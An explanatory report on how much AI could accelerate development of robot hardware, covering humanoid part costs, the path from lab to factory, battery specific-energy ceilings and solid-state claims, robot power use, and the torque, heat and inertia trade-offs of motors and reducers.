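# How much AI could speed up research on robot actuators, batteries and materials

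## What robot hardware needs and how a new part reaches production

Robot hardware is everything in a robot except its software: the battery, the motors and gears that move the joints, the sensors, the onboard computer, the frame and the outer covering. Better software can only partly work around the limits of these parts. A robot with excellent judgement still stops when its battery runs down, and it cannot keep holding a load that overheats its motors. Engineers improve hardware through calculation, laboratory work, long tests and factory building, and AI can help with some of this work far more than the rest.

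If AI systems soon do most of the thinking in research, the speed of progress in robot hardware will help determine when machines can take over physical work in factories and homes. It also matters for armies and police forces, because a government that can buy machines to do their work depends less on people willing to do it. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that software can be copied almost instantly, while every robot has to be built in a factory. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, and about 81,000 four-legged robots, for which demand came from inspection, security and surveillance.

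Some analysts doubt that hardware is what currently limits robots. Zhu and Wang (2026) observe in *Humanoid Robots and Lithium-ion Batteries* that robot makers do not yet put batteries first in their research, because a longer running time does little for a robot that cannot do the job. That is a fair account of today's priorities, but it also implies that they will shift once the software is good enough. Work on parts that take years to develop has to be under way before then.

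### The parts of a humanoid robot

The parts of one humanoid cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Actuators, the devices that turn stored energy into motion, account for 40 to 60 percent of that. Sensors account for 10 to 20 percent, computing and control for 10 to 15 percent, and the structure and the battery for 5 to 10 percent each. The parts list in *AGILOped* (2025), for a small research robot, is similarly weighted toward actuators, with ten at $545 each and two batteries at $150 each. By McKinsey's figures, halving the price of actuators would cut the total cost of parts by 20 to 30 percent. A free battery would cut it by 10 percent at most, so the case for a better battery rests on how long it can run the robot.

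A battery pack consists of cells, the sealed units in which the chemical reaction takes place, plus the casing, wiring, electronics and cooling around them. These other parts store no energy, so a pack always holds less energy per kilogram than its cells, and a robot's pack built from record-setting cells will fall short of the cells' record. Zhu and Wang report that Tesla's Optimus V2 has a 2.3-kilowatt-hour pack that lasts for about two hours of activity, an average draw of more than a kilowatt. Unitree's H1 has 864 watt-hours and lasts less than four hours standing, so it uses over 200 watts just to stand. Legged robots use energy to balance even when idle, as *Humanoid Factors* (2026) explains, and motors and graphics processors use most of the power. By comparison, humanoids on wheels typically carry more than 1.5 kilowatt-hours and run for over six hours.

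A joint's strength is measured by its torque, the turning force about an axis. Torque is force multiplied by distance from the axis, in newton metres. An arm that holds 5 kg half a metre from the shoulder needs about 25 newton metres there, plus enough to support its own weight. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so a gearbox between the motor and the joint, called a reducer, lowers the speed and raises the torque. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid.

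A single figure for a robot's strength is ambiguous because motors heat up under load. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) separates peak torque, a burst of less than half a second, from continuous torque, which a joint can sustain without throttling back to stay cool. The arm in *RAIPAL* (2026) held 20 kg for 60 seconds, while the paper's comparison of robots lists continuous payloads of 5 to 7 kg. A motor may well take longer than a minute to reach its steady temperature, so these figures don't show that the arm is three or four times as strong as the others.

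A robot also needs bearings, sensors, a frame and skin. Bearings let a shaft turn under load with little friction. When they or the gear teeth wear, the joint develops play and the robot loses precision, so bearings strongly affect the robot's working life. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, inertial sensors measure tilt and acceleration, and force and touch sensors measure how hard a hand is gripping. The frame must be stiff and light, especially in the limbs, because the motors have to accelerate it at every step. The MIT Humanoid has around 75 percent of its mass in the torso, according to the survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025). Skin protects the machinery and can carry touch sensors. McKinsey finds many start-ups in this field and no dominant design.

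The hand has to meet all of these requirements at once. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and, by McKinsey's count, another 50 in its newest hands. Fraunhofer IPA's *Renaissance of hardware* calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck, and adds that actuators, gears, batteries and sensors only partly meet industrial requirements for robustness, service life and cost. The parts also depend on one another. A heavier battery requires stronger leg motors, which weigh more and draw more current, while a lighter gearbox allows smaller motors that draw less.

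### From a target to a factory

A new part goes through roughly eight stages. Published lists divide the process differently, and real projects overlap the stages or go back to earlier ones.

| Stage | What happens | Where most of the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a target | Engineers and buyers fix the torque, weight, life and price the part must reach | Thinking |
| Finding candidates | Researchers choose compositions or draw shapes, often with simulations | Thinking |
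| Making samples | A laboratory mixes a few grams, or a workshop cuts a few prototypes | Making |
| Measuring them | Technicians test strength, friction, conductivity or heat | Making, with short waits |
| Testing their life | Machines load, bend or recharge the part until it fades or breaks | Waiting |
| Qualification | A buyer or regulator puts the part through the tests it must pass for a given use | Waiting |
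| Pilot line | A small production line makes the part over and over while engineers raise the yield, the share that meets specification | Making, with waits for each result |
| Factory | Builders put up the plant, and engineers install and tune the equipment | Making |

Faster thinking shortens the first two stages directly. It shortens the waiting for tests only where a prediction can replace a test, so a tenfold faster search speeds up the whole process by much less than tenfold. Such predictions are difficult because they have to span very different time scales. The National Science and Technology Council's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011), the white paper behind a US programme to halve development times, notes that researchers could measure the vibrations of atoms over picoseconds but could not predict from them how a material would wear over years.

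Qualification is also difficult for partly social reasons. Designers will not select a material until someone has evaluated it in service, which can't happen until a designer selects it. The National Academies' *Setting the Scene* describes this dilemma and a similar one about cost. A failed test can also reduce confidence in a material, beyond the delay it causes directly. Pratt & Whitney had turbine blades grown as single metal crystals by the end of the 1960s, but related blades then failed in a military test, confidence fell, and five years of further research followed. The single-crystal blades reached the commercial market in 1982, according to the National Academies' *Materials Development and Commercialization Process*.

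The late stages are hard because making a material in large quantities poses different problems from making a little of it. According to Works in Progress' *Getting materials out of the lab* (2024), a laboratory may make less than a gram of a material a day and a factory more than a tonne, at least a million times as much. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

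Sources disagree on how far the stages can overlap. The white paper proposed running design, systems engineering and manufacturing partly in parallel. *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), a report for the US standards agency NIST, responded that the stages are closer to sequential in actual cases, and that most certification needs a stable manufacturing process first. Yet *Materials for a Non-Steady-State World*, a lecture on how GE Aviation develops jet-engine materials, attributes the company's accelerated programmes to this kind of overlap, with the lead design engineer on the team from the start. GE's experience shows that overlap is possible when one company controls both the material and the product, but a university laboratory with a promising powder is less able to do this.

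A battery additive, for example, is a substance that chemists mix in small amounts into the electrolyte, the liquid or solid that carries ions between a battery's two electrodes. The goal here is a longer cycle life, meaning more charges and discharges before the capacity falls below a set share. A chemist or a program picks molecules likely to form a protective film on an electrode, and a technician mixes them and fills small test cells. The first measurements quickly rule out the failures. A rack then charges and discharges the remaining cells repeatedly, and choosing molecules more cleverly does not shorten this stage. Additives that pass go into full-size cells for the buyer's own tests and then to a pilot line, where engineers check that the thousandth cell behaves like the first. If the existing filling machines can handle the new mixture, the additive is a drop-in change and needs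 no new factory. Problems can still appear late. According to Works in Progress, some battery materials produce toxic by-products in parts per million, which can't be detected in grams of material but are a serious problem in tonnes.

A redesigned gearbox goes through the same steps, with different delays. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a 16 kg, 0.8 m tall robot with 3D-printed cycloidal gearboxes, in which a lobed disc wobbles inside a ring and turns the output slowly. For this kind of gearbox, an engineer sets the torque and weight, a computer varies the shape of the disc, and a printer makes a sample without special tools. Engineers measure the sample's friction and play on a test bench, then run it under load until it wears out. A metal version for industrial use would then need cutting and measuring equipment that holds tolerances of micrometres, and a buyer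 willing to qualify it.

A gearbox designer can look up much of how a known material bends, creeps and cracks, but the inventor of a new material has to find all that out. According to GE's lecture, modifying an existing material or process takes two to five years for a non-critical use and four to six for a critical one. Bringing a new material into a critical use takes 10 to 12 years, and a new class of material or a new way of processing it can take 20 years or more. These ranges come from jet engines, where a failure can bring down an aircraft, so robots may well need less time, though the ordering probably holds for them too.

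### The figure of 10 to 20 years

Writers on AI and materials often start from the claim that a new material takes 10 to 20 years to reach the market. Popkin, in *AI Promises Climate-Friendly Materials*, repeats it without a source. In the same article, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik suggests that self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses each experiment and machines carry it out, could cut the time by a factor of ten, to one or two years. That estimate depends on the unsourced 10-to-20-year figure, so it can't be more reliable than that figure.

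The usual official reference is the 2011 white paper, which gives "about 10 to 20 years from initial research to first use". Its one worked example is the lithium-ion battery, which took 20 years to go from a laboratory concept in the mid-1970s to wide adoption in the late 1990s. Wide adoption comes later than first use, so the example does not quite match the claim. The white paper also quotes the hope of going from "10-20 years to 2 or 3 years" in the National Academies' *A Vision for Integrated Computational Materials Engineering*, a 2008 chapter on computer modelling. That passage offers no evidence for the starting range, and the white paper omits its qualification that the hope applies to "the best scenarios".

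An older source is a 1995 article by Thomas Eagar, a materials engineer at MIT. In lecture notes on *Bringing New Materials to Market*, Eagar summarizes its finding as twenty years from first discovery to large-scale production. A chart of such delays in slides from the Materials Genome Initiative, credited to the same article, includes Teflon, Velcro, titanium and lithium-ion batteries. These are famous successes. The National Academies warn that most case studies of materials start with a success and trace it backwards. This leaves out the materials that never reached production and probably many modest ones that reached it quickly.

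The National Academies base their premise that materials are slow largely on how long products took to spread once they were on sale, which does not include the time from the laboratory to the first sale. They cite a 1971 analysis by Fisher and Pry of how long a new product took to go from 10 to 90 percent of its market: about eight years for detergent replacing soap in Japan, 56 for margarine replacing butter, and 59 for synthetic rubber.

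The choice of starting point can also double the measured time to market. Works in Progress counts about 40 years for lithium-ion batteries, from a NASA cell in 1965 to the mid-2000s, while the white paper counts 20. Titanium aluminide, a light alloy for turbine blades, entered airline service in 2011. GE's lecture dates the company's investigation to the 1980s, but the National Academies trace GE-funded research on the alloys back to 1956. In 2016, five years after the government had promised to halve time to market, NIST's report found that nobody had a consistent method for measuring it. The report proposed counting from when someone states the intention to find a material for a particular use.

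Many of the longest delays are shorter under that definition, because it excludes the years when a material had no buyer. It is reasonable to expect a new class of material to take 10 to 20 years if it needs its own production equipment and has to win over cautious designers, but a better version of something that factories already make and customers already want should take less time. The neodymium-iron-boron magnets that high-torque robot motors depend on were discovered in 1984 and reached commercial production in 1986, in a market that was already buying strong magnets.

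## How far batteries can improve and how long robots could run

Chemists can calculate the most energy a battery could store before anyone builds it. This limit is a useful check on forecasts, because neither people nor AI can find a cell that stores more than its electrodes allow. A robot's running time also depends on how fast it uses energy, which varies more. Manufacturers report running times of two to five hours for humanoids with the same size of battery.

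### Calculating the ceiling

A lithium battery works by moving lithium ions between two electrodes, the anode and the cathode. Each electrode material can hold a certain amount of charge per gram, called its capacity and measured in milliamp-hours per gram (mAh/g). The ions sit in the anode when the battery is full and in the cathode when it is empty, so the cell has to carry enough of both materials. The energy per kilogram of the two together is

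E = V / (1/Ca + 1/Cc)

where V is the cell's average voltage, and Ca and Cc are the capacities of the anode and the cathode. In these units the answer comes out in watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), the usual unit of specific energy.

A common type of cell pairs a nickel-rich cathode that stores 200 mAh/g with a graphite anode that stores 350 mAh/g, and operates at 3.7 volts. To hold one amp-hour, it needs 5 g of cathode material and about 2.9 g of graphite. Together these store 3.7 watt-hours, or about 470 Wh/kg. The finished cell also contains metal foils that collect the current, the electrolyte, a separator that keeps the electrodes apart, and a casing. If the active materials make up 60 percent of the mass, the cell stores about 280 Wh/kg.

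Cells on sale are already close to the practical limit on specific energy, which Scientific American's *Solid-state batteries have reached a make-or-break moment* puts at around 250 Wh/kg for typical cells. *A Brief Review of Current Lithium Ion Battery Technology* (2018) estimated about 270 Wh/kg for the Panasonic cells in a Tesla Model S, assuming each weighed 45 g. Graphite cells can still become cheaper and last longer, but their specific energy can't rise much further.

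Lithium metal holds 3,860 mAh/g, about eleven times as much as graphite, but the cell improves far less because the cathode weighs as much as before. At 3.8 volts the active materials reach about 720 Wh/kg, and a cell that is 60 percent active material reaches about 430 Wh/kg. That is probably too high, because the foils, electrolyte and casing, which weigh about 5.2 g per amp-hour in the graphite cell, do not become lighter when the anode does. If their weight stays the same, the lithium-metal cell reaches only about 360 Wh/kg, 28 percent more than the graphite cell. *A Brief Review*, with its own assumptions, found a gain of 19 percent.

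| Anode, with a 200 mAh/g cathode | Anode capacity (mAh/g) | Voltage | Active materials (Wh/kg) | Cell, 60% active (Wh/kg) | Cell, other parts as heavy as with graphite (Wh/kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 350 | 3.7 | 470 | 280 | 280 |
| Silicon | 3,600 | 3.4 | 640 | 390 | 320 |
| Lithium metal | 3,860 | 3.8 | 720 | 430 | 360 |

Silicon holds nearly as much lithium as lithium metal does, but gives a lower cell voltage. It swells to several times its volume as it charges, which cracks the particles and shortens the cell's life. Halle Cheeseman, a battery scientist and former programme director at the US energy research agency ARPA-E, told Scientific American that silicon-anode cells can already reach 400 Wh/kg, slightly above the table's more favourable estimate. A manufacturer could reach that figure with a somewhat better cathode, or with thicker electrodes, which need less foil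 for the same energy.

By the same formula, an AI search for higher specific energy could gain much more from new cathodes than from new anodes, apart from ways to make lithium metal and silicon last. Even with a weightless anode, a 200 mAh/g cathode at 3.8 volts would limit the active materials to 760 Wh/kg, only 5 percent more than with lithium metal. Keeping the lithium metal anode and raising the cathode's capacity to 250 mAh/g would add 23 percent. Cheeseman argues that developers should now aim for 600, 800 or 1,000 Wh/kg. With lithium metal and a 200 mAh/g cathode, a 600 Wh/kg cell would have to be 83 percent active material by weight, so such targets in practice require a different kind of cathode.

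### Sulfur and air

Sulfur, one candidate, holds 1,675 mAh/g, and with a lithium anode at about 2.2 volts the formula gives roughly 2,570 Wh/kg. Most of this advantage disappears in a working cell. As the battery discharges, the sulfur forms compounds that dissolve in the electrolyte, so the cell needs a lot of liquid. Adding three grams of electrolyte per gram of sulfur, for example, reduces the figure to about 830 Wh/kg. If only 70 percent of the sulfur reacts, it falls to about 580, and the foils, the casing and the carbon that carries current to the sulfur reduce it further. *Structure Matters* (2025), a modelling study of these batteries, identifies another main drawback, which is that cells designed for high energy can't deliver it quickly. This is a serious problem for a robot that has to catch itself when it stumbles.

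Lithium-air batteries take in oxygen from outside, so they need not carry most of their cathode. *Comparing the suitability of Lithium ion, Lithium Sulfur and Lithium air batteries* (2016) gives a theoretical value of 3,505 Wh/kg, but practical estimates of 670 Wh/kg and, for a closed system, about 300 Wh/kg. A Samsung team later built a prototype that reached about 700 Wh/kg for the whole cell, according to *Li-O2 cell scale energy densities* (2020), a commentary on the work. The reaction leaves a solid in the cathode's pores, and the difficulty of filling those pores evenly limited the team's cell. The commentary warns that figures that count only the active materials hugely exaggerate the benefit of such chemistries.

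Forecasts in this field have a poor record. The 2016 comparison also mentions a projection that a rival to lithium-ion, then at 300 Wh/kg, would reach 500 Wh/kg by 2019. In 2026, companies still advertise 400 Wh/kg.

### Announced cells and tested cells

Most of the current announcements concern solid-state batteries, in which a solid replaces most or all of the liquid electrolyte. The solid itself adds no energy, and its main benefit for specific energy is that it may allow a lithium-metal anode, by blocking the needles of lithium that can grow across a cell and short-circuit it. Scientific American reports that two American companies claim up to 301 Wh/kg (QuantumScape) and 391 Wh/kg (Factorial). Both figures are believable because they are within the ceiling calculated above, but they come from the companies themselves. A Mercedes with Factorial's cells drove about 1,205 km without stopping,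 which is good evidence that the cells work in a car but does not measure their energy per kilogram.

Chinese companies have announced higher energy densities for robot batteries. Gasgoo's *Will Robots Be the First to Sample Solid-State Batteries?* lists 400 Wh/kg from Farasis and more than 450 Wh/kg from CALB, which planned to deliver thousands of robot batteries by the end of 2026. With a 200 mAh/g cathode, CALB's figure would require at least 62 percent active material, which is possible but difficult. In October, Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reported that the carmaker XPENG had completed small-scale production of a solid-state battery for its IRON humanoid.

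Farasis also says that its battery supports 8 to 12 hours of continuous operation. Most humanoids now run for two to four hours, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026). Raising energy density from 250 to 400 Wh/kg would multiply that by 1.6 if the battery weighed the same, giving about three to six and a half hours. Reaching 8 to 12 hours would also require a larger battery or a robot that uses less power. GAC's GoMate and the T800 already carry solid-state batteries, but GoMate is rated for only six hours and the T800 for four to five.

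Independent tests of solid-state cells are scarce, and there is no agreed way to do them. Gasgoo quotes a Chinese legislator complaining that the country has no national standard for testing the main performance figures of all-solid-state cells. Donut Lab, a Finnish start-up, announced a solid-state cell with about twice the usual energy density but did not release data for its boldest claims. In June 2026, outside experts presented evidence that the cell was actually a good lithium-ion cell with a liquid electrolyte.

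Even an accurate figure for energy per kilogram can be misleading, because a robot's torso has limited space as well as limited weight. Factorial's cell stores 748 watt-hours per litre, and *A Brief Review* estimates that Panasonic's 2018 cells stored 732. Factorial's lighter cells would therefore run a robot for about 2 percent longer than Panasonic's if they filled the same space. QuantumScape's cell stores less energy per kilogram than Factorial's, but at 844 watt-hours per litre it would run the robot for about 15 percent longer than Panasonic's.

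### Power, cycle life and safety

Headlines about battery cells usually report a cell's best figure, but a cell that excels on one measure tends to do worse on others. Thick electrodes store more energy per gram of foil, but the ions have further to travel, so the voltage drops when the robot needs a burst of power. *Humanoid Robot Batteries* (Hawkins, 2026) explains that when many joints move at once, the voltage of a high-energy pack can drop so far that the control electronics cut out. Peak power can be many times the average. A small humanoid that averaged 133 watts during slow walking briefly drew more than 1,000.

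LG Energy Solution sells the M58 cell for long running times and the H52A for high power. The H52A can discharge at 8C, fast enough to empty it in 7.5 minutes. Rewiring a pack doesn't remove the trade-off between running time and power. *Robot Joints, Lunar Nights, and the Fine Print* (Taylor, 2026) summarizes a calculation for a 56-cell pack that has to supply 3 kW at its peak. Connecting twice as many of the cells in series lowers the current and the cable losses, but each cell still has to supply the same power. It is also wrong to combine the best figures from different products. Farasis advertises 400 Wh/kg and Tailan advertises continuous discharge at 15C, but neither has announced a cell that does both.

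Cycle life is the figure most often missing. A lithium-metal anode loses a little usable lithium with every charge. A cell with no spare lithium that recovers 99.9 percent of it each cycle falls to 80 percent of its capacity after about 220 cycles, or two and a half months for a robot that charges three times a day. At 99.98 percent, it lasts about 1,100 cycles, or a year. A thicker lithium foil provides a reserve. *Design Principles for Self-forming Interfaces Enabling Stable Lithium Metal Anodes* (2019) calculates that this reduces energy per kilogram only a little but energy per litre a lot, because lithium is so light. Drones are an easier market for lithium-metal cells, since their operators often swap batteries or use each one only once.

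Robots also carry their batteries close to people. Industry standards class batteries above 1 kWh as large and apply stricter safety rules to them, and Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that a humanoid's pack may exceed this threshold many times over. Solid electrolytes should burn less readily than liquid ones, but most cells sold as solid-state contain some liquid, and Scientific American reports that large cells still need more rigorous abuse tests. Lithium-metal cells also swell and shrink as they cycle, so their packs need mechanisms to accommodate the movement, which add weight not counted in the cell's energy per kilogram.

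### How much power robots use

A robot's running time is the energy in its battery pack divided by its average power. A 2 kWh pack in a robot that uses 700 watts lasts about 2.9 hours, in the middle of the range that TrendForce gives. The 700 watts is an assumption, because makers of full-size humanoids rarely publish power measurements. Dividing pack capacity by claimed running time gives a rough estimate, which is about 1,150 watts for Tesla's Optimus with its 2.3 kWh pack. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* claims five hours "at peak performance" from a pack of the same capacity, or an average of 460 watts. The two companies are probably describing different kinds of activity.

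Researchers have measured smaller robots more carefully. Ning, Chen and colleagues built a 31 kg humanoid that can walk or roll on wheels in its feet, and recorded its battery's voltage and current while it went back and forth over 160 metres (*X2-N*, 2026). Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii measured the power use of the Unitree G1, another small humanoid, at 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting on a chair, with a single one-minute trial of each (*Stay Seated*, 2026). *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) found that a standing G1 used 135 watts, and that moving one arm changed this by between −5 and +27 watts.

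*Traversing Steep and Granular Martian Analog Slopes With a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robot* (2021) gives measurements for a four-legged robot in several postures. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot has a 564 watt-hour battery that lasts about 90 minutes in typical use and 180 with the motors off, according to the company's *Spot Battery Shipping Guidance*. A drone must constantly push air downwards to stay up. For a 2 kg drone with four 25 cm propellers, this takes at least about 120 watts in theory, and roughly twice that with real propellers and motors.

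| Robot | Activity | Power (W) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2-N humanoid | Standing | 74 | Measured |
| X2-N humanoid | Rolling at 1 m/s, knees straight | 111 | Measured |
| X2-N humanoid | Walking at 1 m/s | 173 | Measured |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | Standing | 111–135 | Measured |
| Quadruped on Martian-type slopes | Motors off | 100 | Measured |
| Quadruped on Martian-type slopes | Standing, legs extended | 220 | Measured |
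| Quadruped on Martian-type slopes | Crouching | 325 | Measured |
| Spot quadruped | Motors off | 188 | Capacity ÷ running time |
| Spot quadruped | Typical use | 376 | Capacity ÷ running time |
| 2 kg drone | Hovering | about 250 | Calculated |

Per kilogram, the drone uses more than 20 times as much power as the walking humanoid. Half a kilogram of ordinary cells would keep it in the air for about 30 minutes. The drone also can't save energy by standing still, as a legged robot can.

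The legged robots spend much of their energy on things other than movement. X2-N's joints did almost no mechanical work while it stood, so most of its 74 watts went to the computer, communications and motor electronics. Spot uses half its typical power with the motors off, so even perfect motors could at most double its running time. Posture also affects power use, because a motor holding a knee bent turns electricity into heat. Scaling X2-N's walking power by weight gives about 400 watts for a 70 kg humanoid. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that a humanoid drawing 700 watts is doing fairly heavy work or running a computer that uses a lot of power.

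### Ways to run longer

The robot that runs 2.9 hours on 2 kWh would run 4.6 hours if its 250 Wh/kg cells were replaced with the same weight of 400 Wh/kg cells. At about 750 Wh/L, the new cells would take up over 50% more space than the old ones. Halving the robot's power use would give 5.7 hours with the old cells and 9.1 hours with the new ones, which is enough for a full shift.

Halving the power is difficult, however. X2-N uses 173 watts when it walks at 1 m/s and 74 watts when it stands. If the standing power stayed the same, walking could add only about 13 watts instead of 99, and even rolling adds 37. Designers would therefore have to cut the power used by the electronics as well as the legs, but better AI software may require a larger onboard computer.

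Better control software saves some energy without new parts. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated G1 under tilted gravity, as though it were walking downhill, and then gradually removed the tilt. When they combined this with training on human walking data, the real robot needed 16.3 percent less mechanical work to cover a given distance. Without the human data, the saving was 4.5 percent, which was within the variation between trials. Mechanical work is only part of a robot's total energy use, so on X2-N, which does 94 watts of mechanical work at 1 m/s, a 16 percent saving would lengthen the running time by about 10 percent. *Scientific Exploration of Challenging Planetary Analog Environments* (2023) describes a new controller for a quadruped that reduced the power for locomotion from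 475 to 403 watts.

Swapping packs gives a much larger gain for a robot that works near a charger. Boston Dynamics rates its Atlas humanoid at four hours per charge. Atlas runs for about two hours under heavy loads, takes 90 minutes to recharge and can change its own battery in under three minutes, according to Electronics For You's *Humanoid robot swaps batteries autonomously to cut downtime*. At four hours per charge, it could work for about 73 percent of the day if it stopped to recharge, and almost 99 percent if it swapped batteries. One spare per robot would be enough, because the spare would recharge before the other battery ran down. Shaik (2026) writes in *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* that Samsung's coming humanoid will reportedly carry two packs and swap them itself in 10 minutes. Factories can therefore run robots around the clock with today's cells,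 and a faster search for new battery materials would not make this possible much sooner.

Fast charging can do nearly as well if the cells can withstand it. Agility Robotics plans to give its Digit 5 a battery that charges in 9 minutes for 90 minutes of work, according to *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. That is ten minutes of work per minute of charging, up from two in the previous model. Agility aims for the robot to work more than 20 hours a day and plans customer trials in the first half of 2027. A robot running around the clock would need 14 or 15 charges a day. If each were a full cycle, a battery that lasted 1,000 cycles would wear out in about ten weeks, and lasting a year would take more than 5,000 cycles. Agility has not published the battery's capacity or cycle life.

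Neither method helps much on a patrol or rescue far from a charger. A robot that walks at 1 m/s and uses 700 watts covers about 10 km on 2 kWh, so it has to turn back after 5 km. With 400 Wh/kg cells, it could go about 8 km before turning back. It could also carry a spare pack, but the extra weight would increase the power its legs need.

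## Electric motors, gears and artificial muscles

The way electric motors make force explains why they use power even to hold a joint still, and it also explains many of the choices engineers make about a robot's joints. Artificial muscles, soft or wire-like actuators that contract without gears, avoid this power use in some cases but have other drawbacks, and geared electric motors still move nearly every robot that does useful work.

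### Torque and heat in a motor

An electric motor contains coils of copper wire and, in most robots, permanent magnets. When a wire carries current across a magnetic field, the field pushes it sideways with a force equal to the field strength times the current times the length of the wire. The coils usually stay still and the magnets sit on the rotor, the part that spins. The force acts at the rotor's edge, which produces a torque. Electronics switch the current from coil to coil to keep the rotor turning. Doubling the current doubles the torque, until the iron that guides the field saturates.

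A current I in a winding of resistance R produces I²R watts of heat, so doubling the current to double a motor's torque quadruples the heat. Engineers therefore compare motors by the motor constant, which is the torque divided by the square root of the heat. A motor with a constant of 0.2 produces 25 watts of heat at 1 newton metre (Nm), 100 watts at 2 Nm and 400 watts at 4 Nm. *Alternative Metrics to Select Motors for Quasi-Direct Drive Actuators* (2022) recommends choosing robot motors by this constant, together with low mass and low rotor inertia, which is the rotor's resistance to a change of speed.

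The copper can absorb 400 watts for a second or so. If the load stays on, the winding gets hotter until its insulation fails or the magnets weaken. Copper's resistance also rises by about 4 percent for every 10 °C, so a hot motor wastes more power for the same torque. The continuous torque is the level at which heat leaves the motor as fast as the windings produce it. Better cooling raises the continuous torque without changing the magnets or the wire.

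Stronger magnets give more force per ampere. A motor with a 20 percent stronger field produces the same torque with about 31 percent less heat. But the best neodymium magnets already reach about 1.4 tesla, and even the most magnetic iron alloys saturate at about 2.4, so an ideal new magnet would be less than twice as strong. New magnet materials may do more to lower price and improve heat tolerance than to increase strength.

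A motor's shape also affects its torque. *Quasi-Direct Drive Actuation for a Lightweight Hip Exoskeleton* (2020) describes a 274 g motor whose rotor turns outside the coils, where the force has more leverage. It sustains about 2.2 Nm, or 8 Nm per kilogram, which the paper gives as 11 times the figure for a commercial motor from Maxon. *Design and Control of a Quasi-Direct Drive Soft Exoskeleton* (2019) describes a 274 g motor with almost the same torque, but reports an advantage of only five times over a different Maxon motor. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on which motor is chosen for comparison.

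### What a reducer gives and costs

Two newton metres is far too little torque for a humanoid's knee. With a reducer of ratio N, the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, which multiplies the torque by N and divides the speed by N. The reducer also multiplies the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by N². When something pushes the joint, the rotor has to accelerate N times as much as the joint does, and the reducer multiplies the torque needed for that by N again.

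The table applies this to a motor with 2 Nm of continuous torque and a rotor inertia of 0.0001 kg m², close to the exoskeleton motor's 0.00009. It leaves out friction in the gears.

| Ratio | Continuous torque at the joint (Nm) | Rotor inertia felt at the joint (kg m²) | Equivalent weight half a metre from the joint | Heat while holding 20 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 20 | 0.01 | 40 g | 100% |
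| 36:1 | 72 | 0.13 | 520 g | 8% |
| 100:1 | 200 | 1.0 | 4 kg | 1% |

Raising the gear ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 cuts the heat of holding a load by a factor of 100 and raises the inertia by the same factor. A high ratio therefore suits a robot that holds loads in place, but one that runs, catches things or bumps into people benefits from a low ratio. The 36:1 row matches the 2019 exoskeleton, which has 290 g of gears and a stated continuous torque of 72 Nm. That is exactly 36 times the motor's 2 Nm, so the figure leaves out the gears' losses.

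Increasing the gear ratio makes a joint accelerate faster only up to a point. With a gear ratio of N, a motor with torque T and rotor inertia J accelerates a limb of inertia L at NT / (L + N²J), which is highest when N equals the square root of L/J. For a 1 kg weight half a metre from the joint, L is 0.25 kg m², so the best ratio is 50:1 if the rotor inertia is 0.0001 kg m². Above that ratio, most of the motor's torque goes into accelerating its own rotor.

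Two actuators in Ning and colleagues' X2-N humanoid show how gearing trades speed for torque. One has a 36:1 gear ratio, weighs 360 g, and reaches 20 Nm and 130 revolutions per minute. The other has a 72:1 ratio, weighs 410 g, and reaches 40 Nm and 65 revolutions per minute. The slower one drives ankle pitch. Its top speed is about 6.8 radians per second, whereas a person's ankle does most of its work in walking at 8 to 12, according to *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*. A torque figure alone would not show this shortfall, although X2-N may not need a human push-off because it is small and can roll on wheels.

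### Low-ratio drives, strain wave gears and roller screws

Robot makers use several designs to manage this trade-off. One, the quasi-direct drive, combines a large, strong motor with a low gear ratio, typically 5:1 to 15:1 according to *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025). The gears are usually planetary, meaning that small gears circle a central one inside a toothed ring. They have little friction, so an outside force can turn the motor backwards, and the controller can estimate the force on the limb from the motor current without a separate sensor.

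*AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot built this way that throws a baseball at more than 30 m/s and catches and bats balls arriving at more than 14 m/s. In a collision, the effective mass at its wrist is about the same as a person's and roughly a tenth of the figure for conventional robot arms, many of which have gear ratios of 80:1 or more. In those arms, the rotors' inertia more than doubles the effective mass. Because its motors heat up, the robot can hold heavy loads only for minutes. It also draws up to 300 amps at 48 volts, or about 14 kW, from an external supply.

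Control software can reduce a joint's apparent inertia by measuring the contact force and making the motor yield. Morgan and colleagues cite a practical limit of about a four- to sixfold reduction. The controller also can't respond until the sensor has measured the force, so even with better AI control, the first instant of an impact would depend on the joint's physical inertia.

The second option is a strain wave gear, often called a harmonic drive after its best-known brand. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses it into a rigid ring with slightly more teeth. Each turn of the plug shifts the cup by only the difference in teeth, so one compact stage can give a 100:1 reduction with almost no play. This suits robot arms that need precise positioning. But the constant flexing and sliding waste energy, and friction makes outside forces hard to detect at the motor,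 so designers often add a torque sensor to the joint.

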